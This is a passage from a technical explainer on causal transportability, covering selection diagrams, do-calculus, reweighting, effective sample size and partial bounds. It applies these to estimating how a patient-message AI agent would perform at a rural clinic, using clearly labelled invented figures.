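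In the last case, Z is a biological marker that the treatment changes and that in turn affects recovery. In the trial, 80% of treated people with a low marker recover, compared with 40% of other treated people. The treatment produces a low marker in half of those who take it in Los Angeles, so 60% recover. Among New Yorkers who already take the treatment, 75% have a low marker. The formula is:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P\*(z | x)

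This formula gives 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%, where the weights are the shares of treated New Yorkers with and without a low marker. If only 30% of all New Yorkers had a low marker, because most of them are untreated, the age formula would wrongly give 0.30 × 80% + 0.70 × 40% = 52%.

Unlike the age formula, the marker formula assumes that no hidden factor, such as general health, affects both New Yorkers' choice of whether to take the treatment and their marker. If such a factor might exist, researchers could run a trial in New York that measures only the marker, which may be much quicker than waiting for recoveries.

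### When a formula exists

Larger diagrams need a general method. Pearl and Bareinboim start with the quantity they want, P(y | do(x), s), where s means "in the target setting". They then rewrite it using the do-calculus, three rules that Pearl developed in the 1990s. Depending on which paths are blocked, the rules let an analyst add or remove an observation, exchange an intervention for an observation, or add or remove an intervention.

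Under their Theorem 1, the result is transportable if the rules can turn this quantity into an expression where s appears only in terms without a do-operator. This works because observations in the target supply the terms with s, and experiments in the source supply the terms with a do-operator. A term with both would require an experiment in the target, where nobody has run one.

The marker case takes three steps:

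1. Split the quantity by marker level: Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s) P(z | do(x), s).
2. Remove s from the first term, because the cities differ only in how the marker responds to treatment, and conditioning on the marker blocks the path from that difference to recovery.
3. Replace do(x) with x in the second term, because no hidden factor affects both treatment and marker.

The result is the marker formula.

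Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, proved that the do-calculus is complete for causal effects of the form P\*(y | do(x)). If its rules can't produce a transport formula from a given diagram, no other method can do so without further assumptions. They also provided an algorithm that either returns a formula or identifies the part of the diagram that makes one impossible. A negative answer is useful because researchers then know that a larger trial in the source setting would not help.

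The smallest diagram in which a result cannot be carried over has a treatment, an outcome, a hidden factor that affects both, and an S node pointing to the outcome. Bareinboim and Pearl proved that no formula exists by constructing two models that agree on all the available data. In both, the hidden factor is a fair coin, and people take the treatment only if their coin shows heads. In the source setting, people recover if their treatment and coin do not match, for example if a trial gives the treatment to someone with tails. In the target setting, people recover when the two match in one model, and everyone recovers in the other.

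People in the target who choose for themselves always make the choice that matches their coin, so observers see everyone recover under either model. If a doctor treated everybody, half would recover under one model and all would recover under the other. The doctor could not determine which to expect from any analysis of the existing data.

For many diagrams, a simpler check is enough. It tests whether a set of variables Z is S-admissible, meaning that it accounts for every difference that matters to the outcome:

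1. Delete all arrows into the treatment.
2. Find every path from an S node to the outcome.
3. Check that conditioning on Z, along with the treatment, blocks all of them.

If Z passes and the treatment doesn't affect it, the age formula applies with Z in place of age. Age passes in the first case because the only path is S → age → recovery, which conditioning on age blocks. In the language case, when the cities differ in how skill depends on age, the path is S → skill ← age → recovery. The two arrows meeting at skill already block this path, so the Los Angeles rate applies unchanged. Conditioning on skill would open the path, so adjusting for more variables can make an estimate worse.

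The check also shows that some differences are harmless. If the only S node points to the treatment, because New Yorkers are more willing to take it, the trial result still applies. The trial assigned treatment at random, so people's willingness to take it did not affect who received it.

### What stays the same when an agent moves

To apply this to an agent, let the intervention be putting the agent to work and the outcome be whether each case ends well. Frauen and colleagues describe an agent's run as a query *q*, a series of actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, and an intermediate output *z*₁, *z*₂ after each action, such as a search result or an error message. The probability of a particular run in the target setting is then a product:

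P\*(*q*) × A(*a*₁ | *q*) × P\*(*z*₁ | *q*, *a*₁) × A(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁, *z*₁) × …

A is the agent's response function, which gives the probability of each action given everything the agent has received and done so far. If the model's weights, prompt, tools and sampling parameters are fixed, A is the same function in both settings, so it has no asterisk and needs no S node. The agent may behave very differently in the new setting, but only because it receives different inputs.

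Two people of the same age, sex and education may respond differently to the same treatment for reasons that nobody measured, and those reasons may be more common in one city than another. Researchers have to assume that such differences don't matter, and this assumption is often wrong. *Beyond Reweighting* (Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler, 2024) analysed 680 psychology studies in which teams at 65 sites had repeated the same experiments. It used each site's results to predict a range for the result at another site, after adjusting for differences in characteristics such as age, education, income and politics, but the actual result fell outside that range too often. The paper also cites a study of welfare-to-work programmes in which such characteristics explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

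An agent's developer can ensure through engineering what those researchers had to assume. But the guarantee applies only to the agent's full input, which includes the exact wording, the conversation so far and every tool output. It also holds only if the supplier doesn't change the model.

The full input is too detailed for a transport formula. To use one, evaluators need support, meaning that the source tests also covered the cases the target contains. Few long messages from a new setting will have appeared word for word in earlier tests, so evaluators have to group messages by a few attributes, such as topic or language. The success rate within a group is an average over its messages *m*:

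P\*(success | group) = Σ_m P(success | *m*) P\*(*m* | group)

Even if the success rate for each message is the same everywhere, the mix of messages within a group may differ. In the invented clinic example, "messages about symptoms" might mostly name the symptom in the city and mostly hint at it in the countryside. The same agent would then have a different success rate for the group in each place. The language problem arises here too, because the group is a proxy for the details that affect the agent, and people may mean different things by the same words. Evaluators can choose finer groups, but each group will then contain fewer tests.

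Knowing how a model works internally doesn't remove this problem. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of researchers who change a model's internal activity and find that it refuses more requests. The experiment shows that the change increases refusals under the tested conditions, but not that it would work on new kinds of attack, even in the same model.

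The terms for the environment can also differ between settings. A search tool may return different documents, and a person may ignore an alert that someone elsewhere would have answered. An early difference like this can change the rest of the run. *When randomization is not enough* makes a similar distinction for beta-blockers, a type of heart drug. The drugs' physiological effects are stable, but whether patients benefit depends on surrounding conditions, including the healthcare system.

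When people work with the AI, their skills are part of the environment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that results from participants who know AI well may not apply to less experienced users. A selection diagram for such a system would need an S node on how users respond to the agent's output, but not on the agent itself.

Researchers can already make some of these adjustments for simpler systems. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) developed a method for estimating a fixed prediction model's error in a new setting before deployment. The method adjusts for a different mix of cases and for outcomes that are missing because of earlier decisions, as when a hospital has test results only for the patients it chose to test. On records from intensive care units, its estimates were closer to the true error than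 those of methods that corrected for only one of these problems.

This is close to what an agent's evaluator needs, since a clinic may learn that a message was urgent only if someone followed it up. The method assumes that outcomes depend on the recorded features in the same way in both settings. That assumption is easier to defend for a table of medical measurements than for a few labels that summarise a message. The method also covers a single prediction, not a series of actions.

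### The objection that nobody knows the diagram

All these results assume a correct causal diagram, and critics doubt that anyone can draw one. Imbens (2019) argues in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* that convincing simple diagrams are rare in economics and other social sciences. Almost any variable may affect almost any other, so it is hard to justify leaving out an arrow unless an experiment's design guarantees that the effect is absent.

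Imbens discusses an example that advocates of causal diagrams often use, in which smoking causes tar deposits, which cause lung cancer. If the diagram is right, researchers can estimate the effect of smoking even when a hidden factor influences both smoking and cancer. The statistician David Freedman objected that the hidden factor might also affect the deposits, that smoking might cause cancer in other ways, and that nobody can measure tar accurately in living people. Pearl did not dispute the criticism and deferred to cancer specialists. Imbens concludes that if advocates won't defend the assumptions in their favourite example, there are probably few credible examples.

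This criticism applies more strongly to selection diagrams than to ordinary causal diagrams, because a selection diagram requires knowledge of two settings. Pearl and Bareinboim acknowledge that it is harder to know which mechanisms two populations share than to know the causes within one.

They reply that people who transfer a result make these assumptions anyway. Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, quotes Cartwright's phrase "No causes in, no causes out," meaning that causal conclusions require causal assumptions, whether or not anyone writes them down. A clinic that adopts another clinic's success rate unchanged assumes that no difference between the two affects the outcome. That assumption is stronger than those in most diagrams, but it is easy to miss because nobody has drawn it. Hünermund and Bareinboim (2019), in *Causal Inference and Data Fusion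 in Econometrics*, add that working out which differences prevent a transfer would be extremely difficult by introspection alone.

The reply is a good reason to draw the diagram, but it doesn't show that the diagram is correct. Someone using a wrong diagram can derive a precise formula and be confident in a wrong answer, while someone who says only that the clinics "seem similar" may be more cautious. The main advantage of a diagram is that other people can dispute a particular part of it. A nurse who sees no S node on "nurse opens the alert" can point out that the rural clinic has no evening staff.

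Agents are also easier to study than smoking or wages in one respect, because their developers built part of the system and can read from the code which tools the agent can call and what information each tool returns. Imbens's criticism still applies fully to the rest of the system, such as why patients leave out symptoms or when staff stop reading alerts.

Data can sometimes replace part of the missing knowledge. *Transportability without Graphs* (Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou, 2025) describes a method that looks for a suitable set of variables without a diagram. It compares outcomes in a source experiment with outcomes in ordinary records from the target setting, among people with the same treatment and the same values of those variables. If the outcomes agree, the variables probably account for both the differences between the settings and the confounding in the target. The method first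 gives each set of variables an even chance of being suitable, then updates that probability from the data. If no set qualifies, it returns no estimate.

The comparison could mislead if two errors cancelled out, so Lelova and colleagues assume they don't. For an agent, the larger difficulty is that the target records must include cases where the treatment was already in use. A clinic that has never used the agent has no such records, so it would have to run a pilot first. Less information may still be enough to calculate a range for the target result.

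### When every pairwise check passes

Developers often extend a system's domain one setting at a time, comparing each new setting with one they already understand. Mishra (2026) proved in *Local verification cannot detect non-transportability* that every such comparison can pass even when the whole set is inconsistent. The paper concerns AI agents that draw conclusions by chaining evidence from one context to the next, but the argument also applies to people who do so.

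Four invented clinics, A, B, C and D, show how this can happen. The same agent handles 90% of routine messages correctly at all four. It handles 70% of messages about symptoms correctly at A and B, but only 60% at C and D. Evaluators compare neighbouring clinics using whatever kinds of message both have on record:

| Clinics compared | Messages on record at both | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both kinds | No difference |
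| B and C | Symptoms only | C is 10 points lower |
| C and D | Both kinds | No difference |
| D and A | Routine only | No difference |

Each comparison is accurate for the messages it used. But an evaluator who goes from A to C through B concludes that the agent does 10 points worse at C, while one who goes through D concludes that it does as well at C as at A. Neither would find a mistake by rechecking a single comparison. The contradiction appears only when someone adds the differences around the whole loop and doesn't get zero.

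Mishra divides the disagreement in a network of comparisons into three parts. Some comes from measuring settings on different scales, and recalibration can remove it. Some appears when evaluators compare three settings that share cases, and they can address it by measuring again. The rest appears only around longer loops of comparisons, and no check limited to two or three neighbouring settings can detect it. This result applies to consistency checks. A check that flagged every large difference might detect some of this disagreement, but it would also flag real but harmless differences.

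The cause is the same as in the four clinics. The difference between settings depends on the type of case, and each comparison happens to use a different mix of types. When Mishra removed the dependence on case type from a simulation, the contradiction disappeared. Collecting more cases of the same kind would not resolve it. Evaluators have to divide the cases more finely, in this example by comparing routine and symptom messages separately.

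In terms of selection diagrams, if the variables used in each comparison are S-admissible, the differences around any loop should add up to zero, apart from sampling error. If they don't, at least one comparison has left out something that matters, although the total isn't enough to identify which one. A team that doesn't know the true diagram can therefore use this test to find out that at least one of its assumptions is wrong, but not to show that they are all right, because errors in different comparisons might cancel out.

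The test also needs loops. A developer who moves from a city to a suburb and then to a village has no second route to compare with the first, so the test can't reveal a contradiction. Mishra found that missing comparisons make evidence look more consistent than it is. In a simulated network with 21 independent loops, removing 40% of the comparisons left about 9 loops to check.

The algebra is standard, and the evidence about its practical value comes entirely from simulations. In these, contradictions around longer loops correlated moderately with the error of the best available estimate (0.37), and those that three-way checks can find correlated almost as strongly (0.33). Mishra also takes the list of settings as given and describes choosing it as the hard practical problem. In the clinic example, someone would first have to suspect that symptom messages differ from routine ones.

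## A worked example: moving an agent from a city clinic to a rural one

Before anyone turns on the patient-message agent at the rural clinic, staff want to know how well it would work there. The rural clinic has the city clinic's test results and an archive of its own patients' messages. Both clinics and all their figures are invented.

At the city clinic, evaluators tested the agent on 1,000 messages that nurses had sorted into three types. Routine messages need a standard answer or a booking, and urgent ones need a nurse at once. Ambiguous ones, such as a message from a patient who feels "a bit odd" on new tablets, could be either. The agent passed a test if it chose the right reply or alert, whatever the staff did afterwards.

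| Message type | City tests | Success rate | Share of city messages | Share of rural messages | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 700 | 0.95 | 70% | 40% | 0.57 |
| Ambiguous | 200 | 0.80 | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| Urgent | 100 | 0.60 | 10% | 30% | 3 |

The overall success rate in each clinic is the average of the three rates, weighted by how often each type of message arrives:

- City: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.60 = 0.885
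- Rural: 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.60 = 0.80

This is the age formula from the Los Angeles example, with message type in place of age. The weight in the last column is the rural share divided by the city share. Counting each routine test as 0.57 of a test and each urgent test as three tests gives the same answer, 0.80.

The overall rate falls by less than 9 points, but the number of mishandled urgent messages triples, from 4 in every 100 messages to 12. In either clinic, an agent that gets 40% of urgent messages wrong would probably fail the kind of minimum safety requirement that Hsu and colleagues propose.

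### What each step assumes

Each step of the calculation depends on an assumption that could be wrong.

| Step | Assumption | How the clinics can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Use the city's test results | The rural clinic gets the same model, instructions and tools | Compare version records |
| Keep each type's success rate unchanged | Within a type, rural messages are as hard for the agent as city ones | Only indirectly before deployment |
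| Assign a rate to every rural message | The city tests included every type that rural patients send | Compare the two sets of messages |
| Multiply by the rural shares | Nurses at both clinics sort messages in the same way, and future messages will resemble past ones | Have both groups of nurses sort the same sample |
| Treat the shares as fixed | Patients don't change what they send because the agent is there | Watch the mix during a trial run |

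The result depends mostly on the assumption about difficulty within each type. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) describes a similar situation in medicine, where researchers can check from the weights whether a trial included every kind of patient in the target population. They cannot test whether the trial's patients were otherwise comparable, and can only make that assumption more credible by measuring the strongest known influences on the treatment's effect. For the clinics, these influences might include how directly patients describe their symptoms.

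The same paper discusses an HIV trial whose results researchers carried over to the US population. It treats the new estimate as exploratory because the researchers did the analysis after the trial, and would give more weight to an analysis whose variables and method were fixed in advance. The clinics should likewise choose the message types before calculating anything. Otherwise, someone could keep trying new groupings until one produced an acceptable figure. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, endorsed by the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology, recommends assessing whether the assumptions and data are adequate before making any formal estimate.

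Reweighting has predicted some language model results well. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used models' scores on existing coding benchmarks to predict their scores on new ones. It weighted each existing prompt by its estimated probability in the new benchmark divided by its estimated probability in the old ones. Across nine benchmarks and four models from the older CodeLlama family, the predicted correctness scores were off by 1.1% on average.

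Hospital data give less reason for confidence. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* tested models that predict which patients will return to hospital. Models trained at one site generally did worse at another, and adjusting for the different mix of patients helped little. One likely reason is that readmission depends on local care as well as on the recorded facts about a patient, whereas a program passes or fails a coding test the same way everywhere. The move between clinics falls somewhere between these two cases, because the agent stays the same but the three labels leave out most of what it reads.

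### How much 1,000 tests are worth

The rural estimate is less precise than 1,000 tests would suggest, because it relies heavily on the 100 urgent ones. The effective sample size is roughly the number of equally weighted tests that would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

The weights of all 1,000 tests add up to 1,000. Their squares add up to 700 × 0.57² + 200 × 1.5² + 100 × 3², or about 1,579. The effective sample size is therefore 1,000,000 ÷ 1,579, or about 633.

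This is only a rough guide, because it ignores the fact that results vary more for urgent messages than for routine ones. A more direct method adds up the uncertainty in each success rate:

variance = 0.40² × (0.95 × 0.05)/700 + 0.30² × (0.80 × 0.20)/200 + 0.30² × (0.60 × 0.40)/100 ≈ 0.00030

Taking the square root and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of 0.80 ± 0.034. The same tests estimate the city's rate more precisely, at 0.885 ± 0.019.

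The urgent tests contribute almost three-quarters of the variance in the rural estimate. Another 200 urgent tests would narrow the interval to ± 0.024, whereas another 700 routine tests would hardly change it. The calculation treats the rural mix as known. If nurses estimated the mix by sorting 200 past messages, the interval would widen to about ± 0.039. None of these intervals accounts for possible errors in the table's assumptions.

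Shi and colleagues limit extreme weights so that a few tests can't dominate the result. If the clinic capped its weights at 2, the effective sample size would rise to about 751, but urgent messages would make up only 22% of the estimate, and the estimated success rate would be too high, at 0.82. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), which compares language model systems, reports that stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size for one system from 0.6% to 95% but did not make the method's ranking of the systems more accurate.

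### Performance and the effect of deploying

The figure of 0.80 is a level of performance, so the rural clinic also has to know how well its staff handle messages without the agent before deciding whether to deploy it. Suppose staff alone handle 90% of messages correctly in the city and 70% in the rural clinic, where fewer people share the work.

| Clinic | Staff alone | With the agent | Effect of deploying |
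|---|---|---|---|
| City | 0.90 | 0.885 | 1.5 points lower |
| Rural | 0.70 | 0.80 | 10 points higher |

The agent performs better in the city but is more useful in the rural clinic. If the rural clinic had assumed that the agent would have the same effect as in the city, it would have rejected an agent that could help. A clinic with excellent staff could make the opposite mistake by adopting an agent because it did well somewhere else.

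The rural clinic's staff already work without the agent, so evaluators can get the staff-alone figure by scoring a sample of their responses, without using a transport formula. Pearl and Bareinboim call a result like this "trivially transportable", because observations in the target setting are enough to establish it.

The effect is less certain than either level because it combines the uncertainty in both. If evaluators at each clinic scored the staff on 1,000 messages, the effect's margin of error would be about 2.6 points for the city clinic and 4.4 points for the rural one. The agent might therefore make no difference in the city, but the rural gain would be fairly certain if the assumptions held.

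### Using language as a proxy for difficulty

Sorting messages by type takes up nurses' time, so evaluators might instead look for a feature that software can detect. All the messages in the agent's domain are in English, but some contain signs that the writer learned English as a second language. In the city, these messages tend to be harder, because many of the patients who send them wait until they are seriously ill to write. The agent succeeds on 75% of these messages and 92% of the others.

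Second-language messages make up 20% of the total in the city clinic and 10% in the rural one. Reweighting by language gives 0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.92, or about 0.90. The true rural figure is 0.80, so the adjustment moves the estimate in the wrong direction.

In the rural clinic, patients of every background wait before writing because the clinic is far away. Language there is unrelated to difficulty, and the agent succeeds on 80% of messages in both groups. As with the language test in New York, the problem is that people in the same group differ between the two places.

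Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, separate these sources of error for surveys in which language models stand in for consumers. A survey may include the wrong mix of people, or it may give the wrong answers for people of a given kind. Applied to the clinics, their formula splits the difference between the rural and city success rates:

difference = Σ (rural share − city share) × rural rate + Σ city share × (rural rate − city rate)

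| Messages grouped by | Difference due to the mix | Difference due to rates within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | −8.5 points | 0 | −8.5 points |
| Language | 0 | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

Reweighting can correct only the part of the error due to the mix, so it removes the whole error when evaluators group messages by type but does not help when they group them by language. Evaluators could not find this problem from the city's data alone, because language does predict the agent's errors there. Nurses could find it by sorting a sample of rural messages by type, but the proxy was meant to make that sorting unnecessary.

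Tigre and Souto require human evidence on the particular question before anyone trusts a simulated survey, even if it matches well on average. They also advise abandoning the survey if its errors are too severe to correct. The rural clinic has the same option if it can't find a grouping that its nurses believe in.

### When success depends on a nurse

The estimate of 0.80 counts a correct alert as a success even if nobody acts on it, but patients need the right care in time. Suppose they get it in 98% of flagged cases if a nurse reviews them, and in 70% if no nurse does. Reviewing a case means reading the message and deciding what to do, not just opening the alert.

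Nurses review 90% of flagged cases in the city, but would review only 50% in the rural clinic:

- City: 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.952
- Rural: 0.50 × 0.98 + 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.84

The agent could flag exactly the same messages in both clinics, and patients would still do 11 points worse in the rural one.

This calculation resembles the one for message types, but review happens after the agent acts and partly because of it. The weights must therefore be the review rates with the agent in use, like the marker rates among treated New Yorkers. The rural clinic has never used the agent, so nobody can observe how often its nurses would review the agent's flags.

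How often nurses follow up receptionists' notes is a poor guide to how often they would follow up the agent's alerts. The agent might send more alerts, or send them at busier times, and nurses might start to ignore them after a run of false alarms. If nurses follow up 80% of receptionists' notes and the clinic uses that figure, it will predict a success rate of 0.92.

As with the marker in New York, the clinic could measure only the review rate, using a trial run that records whether a nurse reviews each flagged case. If nurses reviewed about half of 200 flagged cases, the clinic would know the review rate to within about 7 percentage points. Each point of review changes the success rate by 0.28 points, so this would leave the success rate uncertain by about 2 points.

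*From More to Better* (Chou, Schultzberg et al., 2026) describes a safer test, shadow evaluation, in which a new system runs on live inputs but users see only the existing system's responses. A clinic could use one to measure the mix of messages and how often the agent raises flags. It could not measure the review rate this way, because nurses would never see the flags. The trial run therefore has to send nurses real flags, and someone should later check any that go unreviewed so that patients don't come to harm.

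### A hidden reason for review

Even an accurate review rate is not enough if an unrecorded factor affects both which cases nurses review and how those cases turn out. The city's figures of 0.98 and 0.70 would then reflect differences between the cases as well as the benefit of review. The table gives three explanations that all fit the city's data.

| How city nurses choose which flagged cases to review | Rural success rate if nurses review half |
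|---|---|
| By chance | 0.84 |
| They review the clearest cases first, and review makes no difference | 0.95 |
| They review the most serious cases first, and only half of those would end well without review | 0.75 |

In the second row, 84 of every 100 flagged cases are clear and always end well. The other 16 are vague, and 70% of those end well. City nurses review all the clear cases and 6 of the vague ones. As a result, 98% of reviewed cases and 70% of unreviewed cases end well, even though review has no effect.

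In the third row, city nurses leave 10% of flagged cases unreviewed. These are the milder cases, and 70% of them end well. Rural nurses review half of the milder cases and half of the serious ones, so they leave many serious cases unreviewed. Only 52% of the cases they don't review end well.

In a selection diagram, review is a collider because both the clinic's staffing and the seriousness of the case affect it. Seriousness also affects the outcome, so comparing the clinics on only reviewed cases, or only unreviewed ones, opens a path from the difference in staffing to the outcome. An unreviewed case in the city is probably mild, because nurses there review almost everything else, but an unreviewed case in the rural clinic could be mild or serious. The city's success rates for reviewed and unreviewed cases therefore don't carry over to the rural clinic.

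Evaluators could group cases by how serious and how clear they are, then repeat the calculation within each group. The city clinic could also send a second reminder about some flagged cases, chosen at random. Comparing their outcomes with those of the other flagged cases would help show what review achieves, at least where the reminder prompted it. If neither is practical, the rural clinic can follow patients in its own trial run and measure success without relying on the city's rates.

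### Deployment-weighted scores

Researchers have turned the message-type calculation into a general scoring method. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, define a deployment-weighted score, which weights each test by how common its type is in deployment relative to the benchmark:

score = (sum of weight × result) ÷ (sum of weights)

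With the clinic's weights, this again gives 0.80. The method also assumes that results within each type are the same in both places.

The method also adds a correction for when experts have checked only some of the answers. A model can score every answer, for example by rating its quality. If the answers that experts checked have better scores than the rest, the method lowers its estimate to the extent that scores predict correctness. In tests on eight benchmarks, the correction reduced the average squared error in estimates for individual question types by a factor of about 5.5, compared with using the experts' checks alone. Zhang and colleagues tested only those estimates. Their results for the deployment-weighted score are mathematical and assume that the weights are known.

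In other scores, someone chooses the weights. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives two mathematics benchmarks 70% of the total, a science benchmark 20% and a truthfulness test 10%. It presents these weights as an illustration and repeats the calculation with others, because the preferred model and settings depend on the weights. A clinic can do better by basing its weights on counts of its own messages, although it may still want to give urgent messages extra weight because mistakes there do more harm.

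*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) uses an example to show why an unweighted average can mislead. A bridge has equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, so the average span is 5 metres. The 8-metre spans make up 80% of the distance someone walks when crossing, so the average weighted by distance is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a benchmark that counts every kind of task equally can understate how often users encounter an agent's weak areas.

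The rural clinic could calculate its own score only because the city reported a result for each message type. With only the total of 0.885, the clinic would have had nothing to reweight. The evaluation procedure in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) begins by fixing the target population of tasks and keeping the outcome of each task.

### What trials should state about scope

When researchers test an AI system in a randomised trial, they have to say how far the result applies. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks them to define the target population, including its expertise and experience with AI, separately from the people they studied. They should also describe the setting, including supervision and technical infrastructure, and state where readers should not apply the findings.

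The guidelines include a template for a well-defined claim. It covers the population and task, the kind of access to AI, the effect size with its uncertainty, the comparison, the study length, and finally what would need further evidence. If a trial confirmed the rural clinic's gain, the claim might read: "For messages from adult patients at this clinic, giving staff the agent raised correct handling by 10 points (95% interval 6 to 14) over eight weeks, compared with staff alone. Use at clinics with different nurse cover needs further evidence."

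The guidelines list "oversight intensity" among the differences that require more evidence or an explicit transport analysis, so the drop in nurse review from 90% to 50% calls for one or the other. The guidelines are not yet an accepted standard, since nobody has tested whether following them improves research.

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* adds that a successful trial of AI-assisted diagnosis supports only the combination of model, clinicians and workflow that researchers tested. The trial also supports claims only about the outcome it measured. It might show that AI-written summaries save doctors time without showing that the summaries preserve the clinical meaning.

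### Whether anyone has cleared an agent this way

Three searches of arXiv and PubMed in December 2026 found no published case of anyone using a transport formula to clear a language-model agent for a new site. They did not cover news reports or companies' internal documents, so an unpublished case may exist.

The closest example is a language model that checks clinicians' decisions at Penda, a healthcare provider in Kenya. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes how developers worked with Penda's clinicians to adapt the tool to local diseases, national guidelines and Penda's own procedures. Researchers then compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits, and those who had it made fewer errors. The researchers measured the tool's effect where clinicians were using it instead of estimating it from results elsewhere.

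Outside AI, researchers have used transport methods to decide where a health programme might work. *Mapping the local effectiveness of mass drug administration for malaria* used results from trial villages in Senegal to estimate the programme's effect in other areas. Of the country's 433 communes, the researchers excluded 247 where a seasonal malaria treatment was not standard care and another 57 that were more densely populated than the trial site. They estimated the effect in the remaining 129, assuming that services such as mosquito control were comparable to those in the trial. Someone extending the clinic agent to many sites could likewise begin by excluding clinics without a nurse on duty.

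## Setting bounds when no exact answer exists

The rural clinic could calculate a single figure because the city had tested every type of message, the diagram allowed a formula, and an archive showed the mix of message types at the rural clinic. Evaluators often lack at least one of these. The target setting may contain cases that nobody tested, the diagram may not allow a formula, or nobody may have collected data from the target setting. Evaluators can often still calculate a range, whose width depends on what they are willing to assume.

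### Cases that nobody tested

Suppose the rural clinic's staff look through their archive again and find that 15% of messages describe five symptoms, because patients who live far away save up their complaints. No message in the city's tests named more than three symptoms. The agent's success rate on the other 85% is still 0.80. These figures are invented, like the rest of the clinic example.

The success rate on five-symptom messages could be anything from 0 to 1, so the overall rate has these limits:

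- Lowest: 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0 = 0.68
- Highest: 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.83

If the clinic requires 0.75, the evidence doesn't show whether the agent passes. It passes if it handles at least 47% of the five-symptom messages correctly. Sampling error in the 0.80 estimate widens the range to about 0.65 to 0.86. More tests of familiar messages would reduce that error, but the range would remain at least 15 points wide.

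The city's tests include no messages like these, a gap statisticians call a violation of positivity. *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023) gives the example of an HIV trial that admits only patients whose CD4 immune cell count is below a set level. Even if researchers know exactly how the treatment's effect varies with the count below that level, they learn nothing about patients above it. The clinic has the same problem. If the agent's success rate fell from 0.90 with one symptom to 0.80 with two and 0.70 with three, extending the line would give 0.50 with five, but the agent could do much better or much worse.

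Some types of cases are tested only a few times. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Extending Inference to a Target Population* (2024) divides a target population into unrepresented, underrepresented and well-represented groups. If the city had tested only two five-symptom messages, that type would be underrepresented, and two successes would be weak evidence of how the agent would handle others like them.

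### Testing, excluding or assuming

The clinic can respond by testing the missing type, excluding it from the operating domain, or justifying an assumption that narrows the range.

Testing is the most direct response. Nurses could label 50 five-symptom messages from the archive, and evaluators could run the agent on them. If it handled 40 correctly, the overall estimate would be 0.80 ± 0.033, so the whole range would be above 0.75. Another 150 tests would narrow the margin only to ± 0.030, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the original tests. However, the agent can't get answers to follow-up questions when it is tested on archived messages, so this works best for cases that it resolves in one reply.

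According to *Covariate Selection for Generalizing Experimental Results* (2019), excluding part of the population is the most common way to handle the related problem of treated and untreated groups that don't overlap. Researchers who do this no longer have an answer for the people they left out. The clinic can send the excluded messages to its staff, who handle 70% of messages correctly without the agent. If the staff do equally well on messages with five symptoms, and software can recognise the excluded messages in operation, the clinic as a whole will handle 0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.70, or 78.5%, correctly. However, the patients with the most symptoms would get no benefit from the agent.

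The third response is to assume a limit on how quickly results can change. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) does this for policies that would move a treatment to levels with little or no data. It starts from levels with enough data and assumes that the average outcome changes by at most a fixed amount per unit of distance (a Lipschitz condition). It reports a range even where data are sparse but not absent.

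The agent's success rate was 0.70 at three symptoms, and five symptoms is two steps away from that. The table shows how the clinic's decision depends on the limit, ignoring sampling error.

| Largest change per extra symptom | Success with five symptoms | Overall success | Does the agent reach 0.75? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.77 to 0.80 | Yes |
| 10 points | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0.755 to 0.815 | Yes |
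| 15 points | 0.40 to 1.00 | 0.74 to 0.83 | Undecided |

The result changes at just under 12 points per symptom, and the city's tests don't show whether the true figure is above or below that. Evaluators could write some five-symptom messages to find out, but they might as well count those as tests of the missing type.

Here the clinic should test, because it already has the messages and running 50 tests takes few resources. Excluding cases makes more sense when they are dangerous to get wrong and easy to recognise. An assumption is easiest to defend when even a pessimistic version leads to the same decision. Whichever option the clinic chooses, it should also set a minimum safety requirement for five-symptom messages if many of them are urgent.

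### When the diagram permits no formula

In the earlier example with a hidden coin, the data could not show whether half or all of the people would recover if a doctor treated everybody. The true share could be anywhere from half to all. At least half would recover, because the people whose coin shows heads already take the treatment and recover, but the data don't show how many of the rest would. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) calls a result partially transportable if the data and diagram determine a range for it that is narrower than 0 to 1.

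*Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2024) presents a general method for calculating such limits. The paper mainly uses it to bound the error rate of a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. The method takes a selection diagram and data from one or more source settings, and finds the highest error rate consistent with both. This bound is tight, meaning that nobody could lower it without more information.

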